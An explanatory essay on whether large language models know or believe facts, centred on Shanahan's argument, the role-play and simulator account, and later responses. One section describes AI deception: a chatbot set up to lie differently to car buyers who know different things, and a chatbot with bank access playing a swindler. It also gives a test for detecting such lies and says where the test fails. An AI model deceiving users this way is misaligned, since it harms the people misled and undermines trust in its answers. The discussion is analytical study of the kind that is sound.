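# Whether language models know or believe facts: Shanahan's argument and the evidence for and against it

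## How a language model answers a question, and what belief, knowledge and assertion are

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible word is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such a network. When a person answers a factual question, listeners normally take the answer to express a belief. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a chatbot's answers also express beliefs. Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a model's answer is a different kind of thing from a person's, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" can mislead people about these systems. Judging his argument requires some understanding of how a model produces an answer and what belief, knowledge and assertion are.

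### From a prompt to an answer

Before the network processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words. Tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence.

The network takes in a sequence of tokens and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1. In notation, each of them is

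P(next token | tokens so far)

where the vertical bar means "given". Take the prompt "The country south of Rwanda is". A model might produce the following values, which are invented for illustration.

| Possible next token | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| Burundi | 0.80 |
| a | 0.05 |
| called | 0.04 |
| Tanzania | 0.03 |
| all other tokens together | 0.08 |

To calculate the probabilities, the software converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through the network's many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". The last layer produces the probabilities.

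The model has now produced a list of probabilities, and a further step picks one token from it. The software can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With the invented values above, about 80 draws in 100 would give "Burundi" and about three would give "Tanzania", which lies east of Rwanda. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

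The software then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the longer sequence through the network again. After "Burundi", the new list might give 0.60 for a full stop and 0.25 for a comma (these figures are also invented). The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "Burundi" followed by a full stop has a probability of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Models of this type generate every answer this way, one token at a time, until they produce a special token that marks the end of the response.

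The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The first and largest part of training, pretraining, resembles a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950. A player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and, after each wrong guess, learns the right answer. In pretraining, the network computes probabilities for the next token of a real text, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would get a higher probability next time. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual token, so a probability of 0.80 gives a penalty of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.03 gives one of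 about 3.5.

A model cannot keep its training penalty low by learning grammar alone. Its weights must also encode some arithmetic to give "2" a high probability after "The square root of 4 is", and some literary history to give "Virginia Woolf" a high probability after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". The same process picks up associations that are not facts. A network trained on text in which "he" often follows "The professor said that" may come to link professors with men. Jurafsky and Martin, who give these examples, write that models learn "knowledge of the world" from text. Researchers in the field ordinarily use "knowledge" this way, and Shanahan wants people to think twice about doing so.

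### The bare model, the post-trained model and the chatbot

The term "language model" covers several things, and a good deal of the dispute turns on which of them a speaker means.

The bare model, which Shanahan calls the "bare-bones LLM", is the trained network alone. It takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Just after pretraining, it is good at continuing text but follows instructions poorly. In an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, a user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since such requests often come in lists, but it doesn't explain the moon landing.

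Developers repair this with post-training, which usually has several stages. In instruction tuning, they continue training the network on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses, and it has to predict only the responses. In the next stage, preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response is not always true. In one published pair, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred response included the claim that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies", while the rejected one was a plain "Yes". A later stage rewards the model for correctly solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics.

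After post-training, a model still maps tokens to probabilities, but the probabilities are different. Given a question, it assigns a much higher probability to a helpful answer than to another question.

A chatbot is the whole system that a user talks to, including the model, the loop that samples tokens, and the software that manages the turns of the conversation. When a user types a question about Rwanda, this software puts a hidden text called the system prompt before it, which might state that the assistant is knowledgeable and should answer concisely and correctly. The model then continues the combined text. The user's messages don't change the model's weights. They affect later answers only because they stay in the text that the model processes, and none of it remains in the model after the conversation ends.

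Many chatbots also have tools. To search the web, the model generates a search command as text, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text so far, and the model continues from there. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which a model is asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was made for. The first search turned up the program's name, Front Row. The second, for "Front Row", found no page with that title but listed similar ones. The third, for "Front Row (software)", led to the answer, the function keys on a keyboard. Programs that run code or do calculations can be connected in the same way. For images, developers add a second network that encodes the picture, so that the probabilities of the next words depend on the picture as well as the text.

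When a chatbot displays the words "Burundi is south of Rwanda", they may come from the model's weights alone or from a web page that the software fetched. An argument that relies on the bare model's inability to look things up does not automatically apply to a chatbot with a search tool.

### Belief, credence, knowledge and assertion

In the sense philosophers use, to believe something is to take it to be true, with no suggestion of faith or doubt. People believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, even while thinking about something else. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that what a person believes is a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses, so an English speaker who accepts "snow is white" and a German speaker who accepts "Schnee ist weiss" share a belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in another encyclopedia's article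 also titled *Belief*, describe the usual view that evidence gives rise to beliefs, people reason from them, and beliefs and desires together produce action. For example, someone walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it.

Belief, or at least confidence, comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One standard way to measure it is by bets. If a ticket pays $1 when a restaurant is open and nothing when it is closed, a person who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to $0.75 for the ticket, and has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. The network's outputs also run from 0 to 1, so they are easy to mistake for credences, but each one, like the 0.80 in the table above, is assigned to a token in a certain place rather than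 to a proposition.

Knowledge requires more than belief. The belief must be true, and it must not be a lucky guess. A man who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. Some philosophers therefore say that the believer must also have good grounds. Others, called reliabilists, say that the belief must come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. A fair working definition of knowledge is true belief that is justified or reliably formed, though it seems to have counterexamples. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around 770. Thirsty travellers see a mirage, take it for water, walk to the spot and happen to find water there under a rock. Their belief was true and they had some reason for it, yet they seem to have been merely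 lucky. No repair of the definition has won general acceptance. Most philosophers agree that knowing something involves believing it, though a few dispute this. If the majority is right, a system that has no beliefs knows nothing in this sense.

To assert something is to claim in words that it is the case, and anyone who does so can expect others to hold them to it. "There is beer in the fridge" normally makes an assertion, while "Is there beer in the fridge?" does not. A person can also say the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is, as in "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." People can assert things they don't believe, and *Assertion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a lie is an insincere assertion. Showing that a chatbot makes assertions would therefore leave open whether it believes them. A being might also have beliefs without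 asserting anything.

### The intentional stance and the accounts of belief

People often talk about machines having beliefs. Shanahan's examples are a watch that "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed and a phone that "thinks" its owner is in the car park. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we use the laws of nature, as when we work out a diver's path through the air. He also contrasted it with the design stance, in which we rely on what a thing or its parts are for, as when we expect a jogger's pulse to rise on a hill. The intentional stance is usually the only practical one for predicting people. If a neighbour boards up her windows and buys provisions, the quickest way to make sense of it is to suppose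 that she believes a hurricane is coming.

Shanahan finds it harmless to talk about a watch as if it had beliefs, because nobody takes such talk seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. Whether the intentional stance is ever more than a convenient shorthand depends on what belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

Representationalists think that believing something means having an internal state that stands for it and guides what one does. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls this probably the dominant view but favours dispositionalism, which defines belief as a readiness to act and speak, and on some versions also to think and feel, as if the thing were true. Interpretationists such as Dennett think a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Schwitzgebel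 uses the broader term superficialism for views on which belief depends on such dispositions or patterns of behaviour, not on the underlying architecture. Functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects, whatever the believer is made of, which is compatible with several of the other views. Normativists add that beliefs are by nature subject to a standard, so that a false belief is defective. Eliminativists deny that people or anything else have beliefs.

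### Category mistakes

In *Descartes' myth*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) used the term "category mistake" for treating a thing as if it belonged to a kind to which it does not belong. His example is a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor takes the University to be another building, like the Bodleian Library, when it is the way all the things on the tour are organised. Calling a slow watch fast is an ordinary error, because watches are the kind of thing that can be fast. Ryle thought the people most worth studying were those who use a concept correctly in familiar situations but put it in the wrong category when they think abstractly.

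Shanahan calls it a category mistake to move from "this word is likely to come next" to "this system knows the fact". If he is right, a bare model is not the kind of thing that can know where Burundi is, even if it reliably produces the right answer.

The remaining questions are whether a model's answer expresses a belief and whether saying so misleads people. They need separate answers because saying that a phone "thinks" something misleads hardly anyone, whether or not it is literally true, and a correct description of a chatbot could still lead its users to expect too much of it.

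## Shanahan's argument, step by step

Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also works at Google DeepMind, posted his paper online in December 2022 and revised it two months later. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published the final version in February 2024. He accepts that people will talk about chatbots in the words they use for each other, but asks them to pause now and then to remember how the systems work. His argument begins with three prompts.

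### What a prompt asks

A bare model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Shanahan thinks that anyone who types one of these prompts is, in an important sense, asking which words are most likely to follow it, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human text. He thinks this is true even of the first prompt, which seems to be a question about the history of space flight.

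The three answers relate to truth in different ways. "Neil Armstrong" is right because of something that happened on the Moon. Frodo's return to the Shire is a fact only about Tolkien's imaginary world. "Little star" barely states anything, and the only fact involved is that the words occur in a familiar rhyme. A bare model computes likely words in all three cases, and that computation doesn't distinguish between them. It can also produce the sentence "Frodo is a fictional character", but again because those words are likely in that place. People who use the answers do need the distinction, since, as Shanahan remarks, there is no point in looking for Frodo's descendants in the real county of Surrey.

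### Alice, Bob and BOT

Shanahan then compares two short conversations. Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for years, which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary chatbot, and gets the same answer. She might reasonably remark that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing for both of them.

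BOT is a simple system made up of a bare model, turn-taking software and a hidden prompt. A question followed directly by its answer is not especially common in text, but plays and film scripts contain many exchanges in which one named character asks a question and another replies. BOT's developers therefore wrote the prompt in that form. It describes a conversation between a human user and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and includes two sample exchanges, about 2 + 2 and Einstein's birthplace. Alice's question comes next, followed by BOT's name, as in a script, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

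Unlike BOT, Bob has a communicative intent, meaning that he speaks to have an effect on his hearer. He understands that Alice has asked him something, that she will hear his reply and that it will affect what she believes. He also knows a lot about her, including what she already knows and what she thinks of him, and he shapes his answer accordingly. Shanahan adds that BOT does not know that a person is asking, "even under the licence of the intentional stance". This is one of his bolder statements, since he allows Alice to say loosely that BOT knows the geography.

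Bob can also check whether he is right by looking at the world, consulting Google or a book, asking someone who knows, or thinking the matter through. If he and Alice disagree, they can argue it out because they both accept standards of truth that neither of them controls, such as what a map or a trip to the border would show. BOT can only produce more text, which could include the sentence "I have checked, and it is Burundi" even if BOT hasn't checked anything.

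### The argument in steps

The paper is an essay without numbered premises, but its argument comes to roughly this:

1. A bare model does one thing: it computes which words are likely to come next.
2. It does this in the same way for facts, fiction and nursery rhymes. Only the people who wrote the training text, or who read the output, connect the sentences with what makes them true.
3. Nothing has beliefs about the world, in the full sense, unless it can tell truth from falsehood, and this includes being able to revise its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world.
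4. A bare model has no access to anything outside its text against which to measure a sentence, and no means of settling the matter with other speakers.
5. A bare model therefore has no beliefs about the world, and no knowledge of it in the way a person has (from 3 and 4). If it knows anything, it knows which words tend to follow which others.
6. BOT adds a hidden prompt and some turn-taking software to a bare model. Neither addition gives it a way to measure a sentence against the world.
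7. BOT therefore has no beliefs either (from 3 and 6), although Alice can say that it "knew" the answer as a convenient shorthand.
8. Chatbots converse so well that people easily forget that such talk is shorthand, and come to expect abilities that the systems lack.
9. People should therefore consider how a system works before they describe it as knowing or believing something, wherever the description could mislead.

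The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because premises 1 and 2 describe a mechanism, which does not by itself rule out belief. Shanahan writes that he is not advocating any particular account of belief, but premise 3 is a substantial condition that not everyone accepts. An interpretationist could reject it, because attributing beliefs to a system may predict its behaviour well even if the system cannot check anything. Premise 8, by contrast, is a claim about people's psychology, and evidence about users could confirm or refute it without settling whether BOT has beliefs.

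### A category mistake and a false statement

Shanahan argues that it is a category mistake to grant that a bare model knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" and conclude that the model therefore knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He does not extend this charge to all talk of a chatbot's beliefs, though it is easy to read the paper that way.

Shanahan tests this reasoning on the nursery rhyme. A model that knows "Burundi" is a likely next word also knows, in the same sense, that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle". If the first amounted to knowing where Burundi is, the second should amount to "knowing that twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense because those words don't state anything. Knowing which words are likely is therefore different from knowing facts.

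The test shows that the two kinds of knowledge are different, but not that a system with one must lack the other. Alice could know both that "Burundi" is a likely word in that sentence and that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan also needs premises 3 and 4 to show that a bare model has only knowledge about words.

Shanahan writes that it "makes sense" to think of a whole chatbot system as having beliefs, and he sees no category error in the idea. For a simple chatbot like BOT, his answer is still "no", because BOT does not share our world and so cannot take full part in what he calls the human language game of truth, meaning all the ways in which people use the words "true" and "false" with one another. On his view, the claim that BOT has beliefs is therefore false, but developers could make it true by adding to the chatbot. No improvement in next-word prediction alone, he argues, would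 give a bare model beliefs.

### Emergence and the encyclopedia

Shanahan anticipates the objection that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve the names "knowledge" and "belief", if such mechanisms are the best way to predict text. The objection is based on the fact that large models do many things nobody designed them to do, and that neural networks can approximate any computable function as closely as one likes.

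He replies that a bare model does not make judgements. Whatever the model's internal mechanisms are, he writes, they "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sentences it predicts, since the model has nothing outside the text to compare those sentences with. He accepts that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and he agrees that models encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. But if Alice said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, everyone would take it as a figure of speech. He commends a group of researchers who use the more neutral term "factual associations" for the information that lets a model produce factual sentences.

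The words "whatever they are" make this reply sweeping, because they rule out in advance that anything found inside a model could matter. That is reasonable if being sensitive to truth means being able to check a sentence against the world. It is less clearly reasonable if being sensitive to truth means having an internal state that differs between true and false sentences, since a network might acquire such a state from text alone, and researchers can test whether it has.

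The encyclopedia comparison is also limited, because an encyclopedia stores sentences for people to look up, while a model produces new ones in answer to new questions. Shanahan rejects the idea that models cut and paste fragments of their training text. He says they represent an "unimaginably complex" distribution, which reflects what an enormous population of people have collectively written. A model's answer therefore need not resemble what an average person would say, and it can draw on expertise in many fields at once.

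### Does further training change the question?

Almost every public chatbot runs on a model that has had post-training. Shanahan thinks this does little to weaken his argument about prediction, and he explains why using the example of an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public admires and half detests.

Given the prompt "Boris Frump is a", a model without post-training might assign equal probability to two continuations, one highly complimentary and the other a crude anatomical insult. The sampling step would pick one arbitrarily, and neither would be the model's opinion of Frump. If paid raters told to favour politically neutral answers then score the model's responses, and developers train it further on those scores, the likely continuation becomes something like "well-known politician". On Shanahan's account, giving the model the prompt now amounts to asking which words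 are likely to come next among those that users and raters would most approve of. The resulting model still represents the distribution of words in human language, slightly skewed.

He supports this by arguing that the two kinds of training are interchangeable in principle. Developers could get the effect of the raters' scores by adding a large number of approved texts to the original training data. They could also train a model entirely by approval, though this would take an enormous number of raters and an enormous amount of time. The model would begin by producing random tokens, and the raters would reward the occasional "he said" or "the cat" until whole sentences emerged. He concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that made it.

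If the finished product matters more than the process, then the fact that a model was trained to predict words is also a weaker reason for denying it beliefs. The Frump example fits some kinds of post-training better than others. It fits less well when a program checks a model's answers to sums, because the program rewards correct answers whether or not anyone would approve of them. Shanahan could respond that the model still does not do the checking itself.

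### Why reasoning is a harder case

Shanahan finds it harder to settle whether these systems reason than whether they have beliefs. Logic does not depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever "squirgle" and "splonky" mean. Lack of contact with the world is therefore no objection to saying that a model reasons.

Shanahan is cautious here because of how the model reaches its conclusions. Given the prompt "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore", it predicts which words are likely to follow. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, a model writes out its own steps and gets better results, but he describes this as completing a pattern. In the same way, a model shown that "brink, brank" leads to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" to "spluffy" will follow "crick, crack" with "cruck". A theorem prover, a program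 that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, can be trusted because each step of its computation mirrors a valid step of inference. To trust a bare model's arguments fully, he wrote, researchers would have to take the model apart and find such a mechanism inside it.

A discovery about a model's internal workings could change what Shanahan is willing to say about its reasoning, but not about whether it has beliefs. A bare model would still lack access to the world, which only a larger system can have.

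### From web search to robots

Shanahan then considers increasingly well-equipped systems. The first regularly consults Wikipedia and uses the results to correct the model's predictions, for example by editing its weights. This resembles revising beliefs in the light of evidence, as premise 3 requires, and he grants that it makes the intentional stance more compelling for the system as a whole, though the model inside it remains a predictor. But he still sees a difference from Alice, who did more than update "a model in her head of the distribution of word sequences" when she looked up Burundi. She is an animal who uses language and shares a world with other language users, and people's expectations of someone who believes something come from that shared life.

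In the version published in 2024, Shanahan goes a little further and accepts that a chatbot that can look things up has a form of access to an external reality. He considers "belief" "a little less misleading" as a description of such a system, because people could expect it to seek evidence for what it says and to change its mind. He also explains more clearly that attributing beliefs to BOT is wrong because it would suggest that BOT is answerable to the world, and conversation alone cannot make it so.

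Shanahan next considers whether vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, have the contact with reality that text-only models lack. He says talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that formed hypotheses about an image, verified them, perhaps by asking a person, and trained itself not to repeat the false ones. Most vision-language models of the time instead applied fixed statistics about which words go with which images. Dogs and kennels often appear together in training data, so a kennel in the background may cause such a model to report a dog, even if the picture contains no dog.

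SayCan, at the top, is a robot system that carries out household requests such as cleaning up a spill. A language model proposes small actions, such as finding a sponge, and scores how useful each would be, without regard to whether there is a sponge in the room. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are currently feasible, and the robot attempts the action with the best combined score. If the robot said "I can get you a cup" and then fetched one, a user could fairly say that it knew a cup was nearby. But Shanahan thinks a "wise engineer" might hesitate to say that it really understood the situation, especially if it could perform only a handful of actions in a controlled room.

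Shanahan writes that people should be "just as cautious" about robots like SayCan as about systems with no body, even though SayCan has a body, sensors and effects on the world, and so might be expected to meet premise 3 better than the systems below it. His reason is that SayCan's language model learned from text alone, not by talking to others while doing things with them, and that the robot uses language only to receive instructions and describe its actions. So he is applying two standards, one about access to evidence and the other about how a system learned language and what it does with it. A chatbot with web search partly meets the first, because it has some access to evidence, but searching doesn't change the fact that it didn't learn language among other speakers.

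### The clarification of 2024

Some readers took the paper to mean that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so can never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected this reading and took some of the blame for it. He regretted writing that a bare model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. He also wished he had written that many intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it.

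Shanahan explained that his project follows the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who studied how people use words. He dislikes philosophical claims about what something ultimately is or is not. When he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model produces, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. He had already taken this position before 2024, in a footnote to the original paper. There he explained that whether a word "really" applies to a thing depends on whether we still want to use the word after learning more about how the thing works.

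Steps 5 and 7 then become advice about vocabulary. The point about the category mistake barely changes, because Ryle's category mistakes were already mistakes about the use of concepts. But the advice needs a different kind of support from a claim about what models are. To show that a use of "belief" is inappropriate, one has to show that it departs from the word's purpose or leads people to expect the wrong things.

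Shanahan relies mainly on what the word "belief" is for. He thinks belief is closely tied to behaviour, and that the word's "natural home" is with active people and other animals. A bare model is completely passive, so the word is out of place there, though he now calls this "hardly an interesting case". A simple chatbot does something, and it is more natural to say that ChatGPT knows you are a computer scientist but thinks you wrote a paper you've never heard of than to say that its weights predispose it to produce certain strings. However, even if such a chatbot conversed as well as a person, he would not say it has beliefs in the full sense.

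In Shanahan's example, someone asks whether a pot over there is full of water. A person can walk over, look in and report back, but a simple chatbot cannot. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, in which someone finds something out and then speaks and acts differently because of it. He writes that the need for caution lessens as developers add vision, then actions such as fetching web pages and running code, and then a body, whether a robot's or an avatar's in a virtual world.

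He presents this gradual easing as the original paper's subject. That is a fair account of the paper's direction, but the tone has changed. He originally wanted people to be as careful about robots as about chatbots, but in the clarification he treats a robot as the case needing the least care. The pot example also tests only for access to evidence. How a system learned its language, which counted heavily against SayCan, now matters little to his argument.

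### Role-play as another way of talking

It is hard to avoid a word without a replacement, and accurate descriptions in terms of tokens and weights are clumsy. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests describing a chatbot as playing a character instead. The character can have beliefs, desires and intentions, as Hamlet can, even if the chatbot has none. The first version of the paper came out in May 2023, and the final one appeared in *Nature* that November.

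BOT's hidden prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as such a character would. When a user asks for the capital of France, answering "Paris" is the best way to stay in character as a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The conversation adds to the prompt's brief description as it goes on and may override it, so a user can lead the system into a very different role. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a user. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the training data, which is full of familiar stories about rejected lovers and machines that turn on people to save themselves.

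Unlike an actor, who usually studies one part in advance, a language model does not settle on a single part. The paper therefore offers a second description, adapted from an online essay by a writer known as Janus. In this description, the bare model together with the sampling loop is a simulator, and the characters it can produce are simulacra. At each point in a conversation, many characters might have said everything so far, some more probable than others. The paper describes the system as maintaining all of them "in superposition", with each new sentence ruling some out.

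The game of twenty questions illustrates this. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would choose, say, a teapot and stick with it. The chatbot generates each answer to fit the previous ones and need not have chosen an object at all. If the user gives up, it names something consistent with all its answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. The authors note that developers can easily change this by having the system write down an object where the user can't see it.

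Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals at all, "not even simulated versions". A character can appear to have them, to the extent that the system plays it convincingly. They write that it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no true self behind the characters that a user might expose.

### Three ways to get something false

The account is useful when a chatbot says something false. A person may say something false because she is making it up, is honestly mistaken, or wants to deceive. Without beliefs or intentions, a chatbot can literally do only the first. Shanahan and colleagues still want to distinguish all three cases in chatbots, because they call for different reactions from users, and they suggest that sampling a chatbot's answer repeatedly can help tell them apart.

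| Kind of falsehood | Description as role-play | What to expect from repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | The system invents an answer, as models without post-training naturally do | Answers that vary widely in meaning |
| Honest error | It plays a truthful character, but its weights encode wrong information | Nearly the same answer each time |
| Deception | It plays a deceptive character | Perhaps the same answer each time in one conversation, but different answers to users who know different things |

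Their example of honest error is a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022. It cannot access the web or find out the date, and it names France, the 2018 winners, as world champions. A knowledgeable person would give the right answer or admit ignorance. The chatbot answers as one would expect of a system playing such a person as of 2018. Its answer resembles a mistake made in good faith, but the authors would attribute the false belief only to the character.

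To illustrate deception, they imagine a chatbot that a crook has set up to sell overpriced cars. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the chatbot has to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage, while telling each the truth about the figure they already know. An investigator could pose as A in one conversation and as B in another, and compare the answers.

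These tests require access to the system but no theory of belief, so they are useful whether or not one accepts the role-play account. But they can fail, since they detect the car dealer's deception only because its victims know different things. If a system told everyone the same lie about something no user could check, its answers would be as uniform as if it had made an honest mistake. A model might also have firm information about part of an answer and invent the rest.

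### Objections to the role-play account

Shanahan and colleagues restricted their account to models without post-training. They thought the effect of post-training on the account was unclear, and that the distinction between simulator and character "may start to break down". This restriction is serious because post-training pushes a model towards one character, the helpful assistant, which is the one most users meet. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have since extended the idea to such assistants. In their "persona selection model", a language model can be viewed as simulating a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. They credit Shanahan's paper as one source of the idea.

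Storrs-Fox reports in *Write Up* that when Shanahan presented the role-play account at a colloquium in Oxford, the computer scientist Rahul Santhanam objected that playing a role may itself require beliefs and intentions. A human actor has to know what the character would say and intend to say it. If a language model has no such states, it may be no more accurate to say that it plays a role than that it believes something. Shanahan and his co-authors had conceded part of this in their paper. They warned that the metaphor suggests a human actor too strongly, and they declined to say whether the characters exist as explicit representations inside the system. On that reading, "role-play" describes behaviour and does not require a performer with a mind.

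Santhanam also asked where playing at something ends and doing it begins. A chess computer really does play chess, he said, and may even know the best move, so perhaps a language model really can know things. In the role-play paper, Shanahan and his co-authors see the same difficulty with actions. If a chatbot with access to email and a bank account plays a swindler, the victim loses real money, and they concede that the difference between acting a part and acting for oneself then "starts to look a little moot". They do not apply this to knowledge, but a similar question arises there. A system that plays a knowledgeable geographer, and answers correctly wherever anyone tests it, does for its users much of what a knowledgeable geographer would do.

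Shanahan's caution depends on chatbots not taking part in our world as people do. The philosopher Anita Avramides wanted to hear exactly what they lack, since otherwise nobody can say whether a future system has it. According to Storrs-Fox, she also warned against selling "our words cheap" by applying them to systems that are merely good enough. Shanahan gave a further reason for caution at that event: chatbots do not stick to what they affirm as consistently as people who believe things do. Experimenters can measure this consistency, but it is harder to measure whether a chatbot takes part in our world.

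Dung and Thormann (2026) describe "inflationists", who hold that mental states play a key part in explaining what language models can do. In their view, an account based on role-play would have to explain the same successes without appealing to mental states.

### Has the view moved?

Much of Shanahan's later writing applies the same method to consciousness, which he considers a far trickier case than belief. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) draws on Wittgenstein to ask whether it could ever make sense to speak of role-playing systems as conscious. He develops this further in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). In a post about that paper, Shanahan (2025) asked whether a conception of consciousness can fit such exotic, bodiless systems and also survive philosophical scrutiny.

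Shanahan's position on belief has softened. In *Large Language Models*, an undated overview of his work, he repeats that basic chatbots do not find things out by interacting with the world. But he adds that this "isn't an inherent limitation" and that overcoming it would gradually make it legitimate to attribute beliefs more literally.

Shanahan's most recent statement comes from a conference on the philosophy of AI at the University of London on 21 and 22 May 2026, where he was listed as a keynote speaker (PhilEvents, *Philosophy of AI Conference 2026*). He reportedly said that he is now less resistant to saying that language models "really" have beliefs, and that he adds fewer qualifications than he used to. His exact wording is uncertain because the available record, ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026), is a rough English transcript with gaps, published on a cryptocurrency news site,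 and it places the talk at a different university.

He reached this point by first considering a car's navigation system. His wife might say that it thinks they are in the car park, but on reflection neither of them would insist on this, because the device has no idea what a car park is and cannot discuss one. A text-only chatbot of 2023 could discuss his boiler and its pipes at length. He would have wanted to say that it knew about boilers, but he held back because nothing in the exchange of text tested what it said against the world. The systems of 2026 can also search the web, take in images, send emails and edit files. ChainCatcher reports that he tied his new readiness to use such words to his earlier prediction that "belief" would fit better as language models became parts of larger systems.

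On this evidence, the standard in premise 3 has stayed much the same and more systems now come closer to meeting it. In the talk, Shanahan also gave internal mechanisms a role they did not have in his earlier discussion of belief. Researchers at Anthropic had found that when a model adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. Learning this made him more willing to say that the model really understands addition, though in a peculiar way. That fits what he wrote about reasoning in 2022, since doing a sum, like working through a syllogism, requires no contact with the world.

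Shanahan remained firmer about agency, saying that no current machine acts on its own behalf in the sense that a living thing acts to maintain itself.

Shanahan suggested in the original paper that living with "exotic, mind-like entities" might change how people use "believes" and "thinks", or lead them to adopt new words, but that this would take time. In the 2026 talk, he said that even the core principles behind such words change with people's way of life, and that advanced AI may already be changing those principles.

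## Whether training on word prediction rules out belief

Shanahan came to regret his sentence about models only predicting sequences, but many other people have made the same inference, often more bluntly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called large language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Everyone in the dispute agrees that a bare model predicts words, but they disagree about whether this implies anything about belief.

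### What a training objective leaves out

Millière and Buckner describe a mistake they call the redescription fallacy. It is the argument that developers train language models to predict the next token, so the models only predict tokens and can't have more sophisticated abilities such as reasoning. This argument ignores post-training, which optimises a model for other things. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

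The point about objectives applies even to a bare model. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, observe that continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is an arithmetic task and that many other prompts pose logic problems. "Next-token prediction" covers all these tasks, whether a network performs them by calculating and reasoning or by some shortcut. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that networks trained to predict words learn vectors that represent the words' meanings rather well.

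Millière and Buckner still think the objective and the training data matter. Mathematicians can prove that some network designs cannot solve certain problems, and an ability may look less impressive once researchers examine the data. For example, a model trained on thousands of chess games will naturally produce plausible moves. But to find out what a trained model can do, researchers usually have to experiment on it.

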